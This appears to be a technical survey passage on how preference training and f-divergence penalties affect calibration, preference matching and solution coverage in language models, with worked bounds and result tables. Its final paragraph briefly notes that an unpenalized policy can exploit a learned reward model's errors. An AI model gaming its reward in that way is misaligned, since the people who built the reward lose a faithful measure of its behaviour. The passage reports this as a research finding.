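A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% probability are correct. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that RLHF damages calibration, and argue that keeping the policy close to its reference limits the damage. Preference training can also distort a second kind of calibration, in which the probability a policy gives a response matches the share of people who prefer it. This kind applies to requests that have no correct answer, such as "suggest a drink".

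### Expected calibration error

In the f-DPO paper, the policy answers a question by drawing an answer at random from its own distribution, and the probability of the drawn answer counts as its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = E_p[ |P(answer is correct given confidence p) − p| ].

Suppose that on every question a model gives one of four options a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each, and that the favoured option is right 50% of the time and each of the others 16.7%. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.20 for the favoured option, which the model samples 70% of the time, and 0.067 for each of the others, which it samples 30% of the time in total. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.16.

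The more common definition uses only the most likely answer, which gives an ECE of 0.20 here. With two options the definitions agree, because overconfidence in one option means equal underconfidence in the other. Under either definition, a model that gives every option 25% has an ECE of zero, so ECE has to be read alongside accuracy.

### A bound on the change in calibration error

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues compares any two policies. Applied to a trained policy and its reference, it states that

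ECE(π) − ECE(π_ref) ≤ 2 E_x[ ψ_f(D_f(π, π_ref)) ],

where f is strictly convex and ψ_f is a function that goes to zero as the divergence does. If the reference policy is well calibrated and the trained policy stays close to it, the trained policy should then be well calibrated too.

The proof has three steps. Let p(y) be the probability that y is the correct answer to a given question.

1. Write the ECE as the average over questions of Σ π(y) |p(y) − π(y)|.
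2. Show that replacing π by π_ref changes this sum by at most four times the total variation distance between them.
3. Bound the total variation by the chosen f-divergence. For KL, Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The resulting bounds are 2√(2 KL) for KL, in either direction, and 4√(2 JS) for Jensen-Shannon under its usual definition.

An ECE cannot exceed 1, so the KL bound is uninformative once the divergence passes 0.125 nats, and the Jensen-Shannon bound is uninformative past 0.031. In their sentiment experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, for which the KL bound ranges from 4.9 to 9.8. These targets apply to whole responses, and the divergence over a few answer options can be much smaller. But moving a two-way choice from 50/50 to 75/25 gives a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, which is already above the 0.125 threshold.

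The theorem also fails for ECE as defined, because of step 1. ECE groups together all questions on which the model has the same confidence, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. The sum in step 1 treats each question separately, without this cancellation, so it is at least as large as the ECE and often much larger.

The bound fails in a simple case with two-option questions that each have one right answer. A reference policy that gives each option a probability of 50% is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. If the trained policy gives the right answer a probability of 51% on every question, its 51%-confidence answers are always right and its 49%-confidence answers are always wrong, so its ECE is 0.49. The KL divergence is only 0.0002, for which the bound allows ECE to increase by at most 0.04.

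The example is artificial and the trained policy is underconfident, but it still rules out the general guarantee. The proof does bound the per-question error, but that error is 0.5 for the 50/50 policy, which ECE rates as perfectly calibrated. The argument also does not favour any particular divergence, since every version uses total variation.

### Calibration during f-DPO training

Wang and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) while training Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues with β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. They treated each pair as a two-way question whose correct answer is the response the annotator preferred. ECE rose during training, but it rose less with a larger β.

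"Beyond Reverse KL" plots curves for reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and three α-divergences, but draws no conclusion about which is best calibrated. A ranking at equal β would be hard to interpret, because models trained with different divergences at the same β can drift different distances from the reference model.

How to interpret the rise in ECE depends on how confidence was computed, which the paper describes as exponentials of normalized scores for the two strings. If the scores are total log-probabilities, a difference of 10 nats gives one string a confidence of 99.995%. If they are averages per token, the same difference over 200 tokens gives 51.2%. With total log-probabilities, an untrained model would have confidence near 100% on most pairs but pick the preferred response little better than chance, so its ECE would start near one half. Per-token averages fit a rising ECE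 more easily, but the rise could then come from accuracy improving while confidence stays near 50%. That would be underconfidence, whereas the usual complaint about RLHF is overconfidence.

Neither reading tests the probability that DPO fits to the labels, which is the implied win probability σ(m). This probability can match annotators' choices even when the probabilities of the strings themselves are far from matching them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that DPO has to push the model towards overconfidence in preferred outputs to predict preferences accurately. ECE could be computed from σ(m) to measure the calibration of f-DPO's preference predictions, and on factual questions to measure the calibration of its answers.

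### Factual answers after DPO

Factual questions give the clearest evidence of overconfidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They took the most likely letter as the model's answer, and that letter's share of the total probability on the four letters as the model's confidence. The table shows the three models trained with DPO.

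| Model | ECE after DPO | With temperature scaling | After fine-tuning | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Tulu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by one constant chosen on separate data, so it flattens the probabilities without changing which answer is most probable. It removed between 40% and 60% of the calibration error, so much of that error was overconfidence spread fairly evenly over the questions.

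The fine-tuning used 3,000 questions and the ordinary supervised loss, −log π(correct letter). Adding a term that directly penalized calibration error made little difference in this setting. The supervised loss is lowest on average when the probabilities of the letters match how often each is correct, so it already rewards calibration. The improvement carried over to a fourth dataset, ARC-Challenge, where the ECE of the three models fell from 12–13% to 2–7%.

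A second version of the fine-tuning, which also trained the model to predict the text of the questions, raised the Tulu model's accuracy to 83.4% but left its ECE at 9.0% even with the calibration term. Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while perfectly calibrated. They argue that aligned models are usually below this threshold and that the more heavily trained ones are above it.

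These results do not show how often DPO damages calibration, because Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose models for their poor calibration. They found that Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B had decent calibration. They also tracked the Tulu model's ECE from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to DPO, which is better evidence that DPO contributes to poor calibration. They did not vary the penalty divergence.

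The choice of divergence did matter in a related problem. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) fine-tunes a model to report calibrated confidence and penalizes changes to its original output distribution. Neither direction of KL was enough for the best performance, so the method uses Jensen-Shannon divergence. The finding does not apply to f-DPO, because the penalty in this method only preserves the model's answers while another loss trains its confidence. In f-DPO, the penalty has to prevent overconfidence by itself.

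### Calibration to the spread of preferences

When a question has no correct answer, a calibrated policy would reproduce the spread of opinion. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, it would suggest coffee 70% of the time when choosing between them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model it requires

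π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)).

The usual optimum differs from this by dividing the reward by β and multiplying by the reference policy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that common values of β raise the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power.

The next table shows the size of the effect for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, when 70% of annotators prefer the first. The calculation uses the f-DPO generators and the values of β from the calibration experiment.

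| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 99.98% | 94.4% | 71.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 99.99% | 98.0% | 83.8% |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 98.0% | 89.3% | 70.9% |
| Forward KL | 94.4% | 85.3% | 69.8% |

At β = 0.1, every penalty leaves the minority with almost no probability, even though the reward is exactly right. The Jensen-Shannon penalty gives the most extreme figures, partly because its generator is unscaled.

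Forward KL comes closest to 70% at each β, but no single β makes it match every split of opinion. It needs β = 0.97 to reproduce a 60/40 split, 0.89 for 70/30 and 0.49 for 90/10. Reverse KL reproduces all three at β = 1, provided the reference policy assigns the two responses equal probability.

A language model's reference policy almost never gives two responses equal probability. When Xiao, Li and colleagues drew pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. They suspect that the reference model's imbalance comes from differences in length, because a text's probability shrinks with every token. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained policy virtually ignores the minority's choice. The penalty causes this, so even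 a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it.

### Whether another divergence removes the bias

Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that the bias remains under any f-divergence. Their general formula omits λ, but the conclusion holds with λ restored. If annotators are evenly split between two responses, the rewards are equal, so the stationarity condition gives both responses the same density ratio and the trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds. If the reference favours one response 90/10, so does the trained policy, for any smooth penalty and any β, unless that policy gives both responses zero probability.

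The stronger claim, that preference collapse persists under any f-divergence, assumes a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax model never gives. For small positive probabilities, the choice of divergence matters a great deal. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, and β = 1. In a two-response calculation, the optimal policy gives it about 0.01% of the time under reverse KL and 78% under forward KL. If only 60% prefer it, its reward advantage is below β and its probability stays near zero under both. Forward KL can thus give high probability to a rare response that almost everyone prefers, but it would do the same for one with an inflated reward.

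Xiao, Li and colleagues looked for a regularizer R(π) that makes the matching policy optimal when added to the reward. Under that policy, the reward equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this into the stationarity condition r + R + πR′ = constant gives (πR)′ = −log π + constant, so R = −log π, up to terms that do not affect the optimum. This is an entropy bonus, equivalent to a reverse KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

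Training OPT-1.3B with the bonus alone and no fluent reference policy gave a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for the usual KL penalty. The practical version therefore applies the bonus only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and uses the reverse KL penalty for the rest.

Calibration was tested by drawing two responses per prompt and measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's relative preference and the reward model's, where zero means a perfect match. The last column uses the best of three thresholds for each row.

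| Model | β | Usual KL penalty | Conditional matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The headline improvement of 29% to 41% combines the Llama result at β = 1 with the OPT result at β = 0.1. Across all four rows of the table, the reduction ranges from 13% to 41%. The remaining mismatch is also large, since the best result is about 0.69, the score of a policy that always chose one response when the reward model was evenly split. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the best-matching model also wrote responses more than twice as long as the KL-penalized one, and its reported entropy was lower (0.79 against 1.05). All the comparisons are with reverse KL, so how much another f-divergence would reduce the mismatch in a trained model remains untested.

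## Experiments in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check an answer by comparing a number with the known solution, running a database query or verifying a formal proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Because the program can grade any number of attempts, researchers can test whether variety in a model's answers is useful, which they could not do in the experiments on preference data.

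The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all.

### Why accuracy rises while coverage falls

Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 30% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If, after training, it always solves 70 of the problems and never solves the other 30, both figures become 70%.

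GRPO can easily produce this pattern. It draws a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Updates for other problems still change the shared parameters and can erase the rare solution.

Reinforcement learning can also favor one correct solution to a problem over another. In a softmax over whole answers, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to an answer's logit is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. If two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, the first answer's gradient is three times as large, so its lead widens even though both are equally correct.

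In theory, a penalty for drift from the starting model prevents this. All correct answers have the same reward, so under every strictly convex, smooth f-divergence the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the starting model. The penalty determines only how much probability stays on wrong answers. With reverse KL, β = 0.1 and a starting model that is right 20% of the time, the optimal policy is right 99.98% of the time and makes every correct answer about five times as likely. If a model trained with this penalty loses solutions, training has failed to reach the optimum, for example because of limited samples or limited capacity.

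### A penalty only on solved problems

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute the loss of coverage to the usual training objectives. They argue that reverse KL narrows the policy to a few likely solutions, and that training with no penalty does nothing to stop the model from forgetting. They expect forward KL to work like rehearsal because it heavily penalizes dropping solutions. Their claim about reverse KL is wrong for the exact optimum but could still hold for trained models.

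Their method, DPH-RL, splits the training problems before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The starting model answers each problem eight times. If at least six answers are correct (seven for the stronger Qwen model), the problem counts as solved.
2. For each solved problem, the starting model writes one more answer. If it is correct, they store it. Otherwise they drop the problem or move it to the unsolved group.
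3. On unsolved problems, the model trains on the reward alone, with no divergence penalty.
4. On solved problems, it trains on the divergence alone, computed from the stored answers and multiplied by a coefficient η.

With forward KL, the loss on a stored answer is log π_ref − log π. The first term is constant, so minimizing the loss is ordinary supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. With Jensen-Shannon, the loss is the generator evaluated at u = π/π_ref. Neither penalty requires running the starting model during training.

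The forward KL loss keeps falling as a stored answer's probability rises, while the Jensen-Shannon loss is lowest at u = 1 and so holds the answer at its original probability. However, the Jensen-Shannon gradient shrinks as u approaches zero, so this loss does little to recover an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing.

### Results on database queries and mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD benchmark. They tested it on BIRD, Spider (another query benchmark) and six mathematics sets not used in training. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that also has no KL penalty. The single attempt is greedy, so the model always takes the most likely token. All figures are percentages.

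| Training | BIRD, 1 attempt | BIRD, 16 | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 | Mathematics, 8 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL, all problems | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2, solved problems | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5, solved problems | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
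| α = 0.8, solved problems | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL, solved problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon, solved problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Every method improved accuracy on BIRD but reduced coverage at 16 attempts. With forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, the model lost much less on Spider than with GRPO or DAPO, and almost nothing on mathematics.

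The three α rows give the cleanest evidence about the divergence because they share the same selection of problems and the same η of 0.01. Coverage on both query benchmarks rises steadily with α, while accuracy on BIRD barely changes. Forward KL continues the trend.

Jensen-Shannon probably leads on BIRD because its penalty is stronger. Its η is 0.2, and Li and colleagues halve its generator, which gives f″(1) = ¼. Near the starting model, this makes the penalty five times as strong as the forward KL one. At η = 0.05, where the two penalties have roughly the same strength, Jensen-Shannon scored 70.9% on BIRD and 83.8% on Spider at 16 attempts, below forward KL on both.

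The comparison with reverse KL is much weaker. The reverse KL run penalized every problem, including the unsolved ones, and no run applied reverse KL to solved problems only. Li and colleagues state that the reverse KL baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation. If the baseline put the low-variance KL estimate in the loss, like the GRPO pseudocode that Tang and Munos criticized, it was in effect a second forward KL run with a different set of penalized problems.

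The choice of which problems to penalize mattered at least as much as the choice of divergence. When a problem counted as solved only if all eight answers were correct, 692 of the 8,958 training problems received the Jensen-Shannon penalty. Li and colleagues recommend this setting, which gave 16-attempt coverage of 73.5% on BIRD and 87.2% on Spider. When every problem received both the reward and the penalty, coverage on BIRD reached 76.6%, above the starting model's, but accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. Li and colleagues selected models by their 16-attempt score on BIRD, which probably makes all the BIRD figures somewhat optimistic.

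They also trained two models on mathematics problems. The next table shows accuracy over repeated samples and coverage at 8 to 64 attempts, both averaged over seven test sets.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, coverage | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.0 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 20.9 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 67.7 |
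| Reverse KL | 20.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL | 21.3 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 70.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 22.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 70.7 |

Coverage did not collapse for Qwen, even under plain GRPO. Forward KL led reverse KL by 2.4 points on that model, entirely because it solved five more problems across the two AIME competition sets, which have 30 problems each. The differences on the other five sets canceled out.

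On a 32-billion-parameter model for database queries, training with the Jensen-Shannon divergence raised BIRD coverage at 16 attempts from 79.8% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.8%. Li and colleagues report no reverse KL run at that size.

One experiment tested variety using a starting model built to write database queries in five recognizable styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, most sets of 32 samples contained only one style, whereas the model trained with forward KL still used several.

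### Recent answers as the reference

*DyJR* (2026) stores correct answers from the last eight training steps and adds a Jensen-Shannon loss that keeps their token probabilities close to those the model assigned when it generated them. The reference is a recent version of the policy, so the loss slows drift but does not tie the model to its starting point.

The paper compares divergences with the store and the coefficient fixed. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 34.1% with Jensen-Shannon, 32.5% with forward KL, 29.4% with reverse KL and 29.8% with GRPO alone. The forward and reverse KL figures come from single runs. Changing the Jensen-Shannon coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01 lowered accuracy to 32.7%, and changing it to 0.2 lowered accuracy to 30.9%, so forward KL might have matched Jensen-Shannon if its coefficient had been tuned.

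The form of the generator may also have affected the ranking. A loss f(u) on a stored token has the gradient u f′(u) ∇log π. At u = 1, the factor u f′(u) is 0 for the Jensen-Shannon generator, −1 for −log u (forward KL) and 1 for u log u (reverse KL). The resulting gradients would average to zero over unfiltered samples from the reference, but only correct answers were stored. The forward KL loss therefore makes correct answers more likely even where the policy has not drifted. A reverse KL loss computed directly from u log u would make them less likely, which could explain why reverse KL did worse than no penalty. Li and colleagues also stored only correct answers, so their forward KL run has the same effect.

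*DyJR* also measured how many different strategies a model used across 16 solutions to each of 50 problems, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The starting model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, compared with 12% after training with GRPO and 58% after training with the Jensen-Shannon method. The count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, and the test did not cover the other divergences.

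DPH-RL scored 31.3% on the mathematics benchmarks in this study, only half a point above DAPO. Its four scores on database queries exactly match the Jensen-Shannon scores published by Li and colleagues, while the GRPO and DAPO scores differ from the published ones. The DPH-RL scores were therefore probably copied rather than rerun.

### Filtering the starting model

Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences to fit the policy to the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers. The optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty approaches this distribution as β goes to zero.

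Their α is reversed, but the values below keep the convention in which 0 is reverse KL and 1 is forward KL. Up to scale, the pseudo-reward is (p/π)^α − 1, where p is the target probability. For a correct answer with p/π = 100, (p/π)^α is 100 at α = 1, 10 at α = 0.5 and 1.005 at α = 0.001. Near α = 0, all correct answers therefore count almost equally, as in reinforcement learning without a penalty.

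They also prove a formula that explains the trade-off. Let q be the probability that the policy answers correctly, and π_c the policy restricted to correct answers. For α between 0 and 1,

D(π, p) = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)) + q^(1−α) · D(π_c, p).

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes departures from the target's distribution over correct answers. As α approaches 0, the first term grows like (1 − q)/α and dominates the second. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes −log q + KL(p‖π_c), so both terms matter.

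The paper's toy example has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the target splits its probability evenly between the correct ones. At α = 1, the divergence is 0.42 for a policy that gives each answer a probability of about a third, and 0.57 for one that gives the correct answers 80% and 10%. At α = 0.01, the first policy has the higher divergence, 34.1 compared with 10.3 for the second.

Their theorem prover writes proofs in the Lean language, so a program can verify them. It trained on about 10,000 problems, with 200 held out for testing. The last column gives the entropy of the proof steps over 256 attempts per problem.

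| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| Forward KL (α = 1) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| α = 0.75 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 2.62 |
| α = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| α = 0.01 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 1.70 |
| α = 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| GRPO, reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |

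As α falls, accuracy rises while coverage and variety shrink, all fairly smoothly. Each test problem is worth half a point of coverage, and the best setting solved only four more problems than the starting model. The model solved ten fewer than the starting model with α = 0.001 and eleven fewer after plain GRPO, so the losses were larger than the gain. For one test problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

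A strong reverse KL penalty gave nearly the same result as forward KL fitting, with accuracy one point lower and two fewer problems solved. Reverse KL therefore does not always reduce coverage, and increasing β can have much of the same effect as changing the divergence. The same run also shows that a trained model can be far from its optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would almost never fail on a problem that the starting model solves half the time, but the trained model's accuracy was only 60.7%.

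### From checkers to preference rewards

The penalties differed little in the closest test with a learned reward. Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, used GRPO to train two image generators, Janus-7B and LlamaGen, with HPS-v2.1, a reward model of human preferences. They changed only the penalty, which compares the policies token by token.

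Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL differed in reward by at most 0.0011 across three benchmarks and both models, with scores ranging from 0.22 to 0.29. Forward KL did not consistently produce more varied images. On LlamaGen, reverse KL had the highest perceptual difference between images on all three benchmarks (0.559 against 0.528 for forward KL on one of them), while on Janus the order changed from benchmark to benchmark. The tables do not include the spread across runs.

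Chiang and colleagues nevertheless favour Jensen-Shannon, partly because its generator has f′(1) = 0, whereas f′(1) is 1 for their reverse KL generator and −1 for their forward KL generator. In this setting the samples come from the policy, so a constant offset in f′ doesn't change the expected gradient and can only add noise.

Forward KL suits verifiable rewards because its main weakness as a penalty is that it does little to discourage rare answers with inflated rewards, and verifiable rewards limit that inflation. A Lean checker verifies every step of a proof, which almost rules out inflated rewards. Checks on database queries and final numbers are looser because a wrong query can return the right result and faulty reasoning can reach the right number, but the reward still cannot exceed 1. These studies therefore test whether a penalty preserves useful variety in answers and provide little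 evidence about over-optimization.

Training on unsolved problems with the reward alone, without a divergence penalty, transfers especially poorly to preference optimization. A learned reward model does not clearly separate solved prompts from unsolved ones, and on prompts without a penalty the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, as the unpenalized policy did in the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues.
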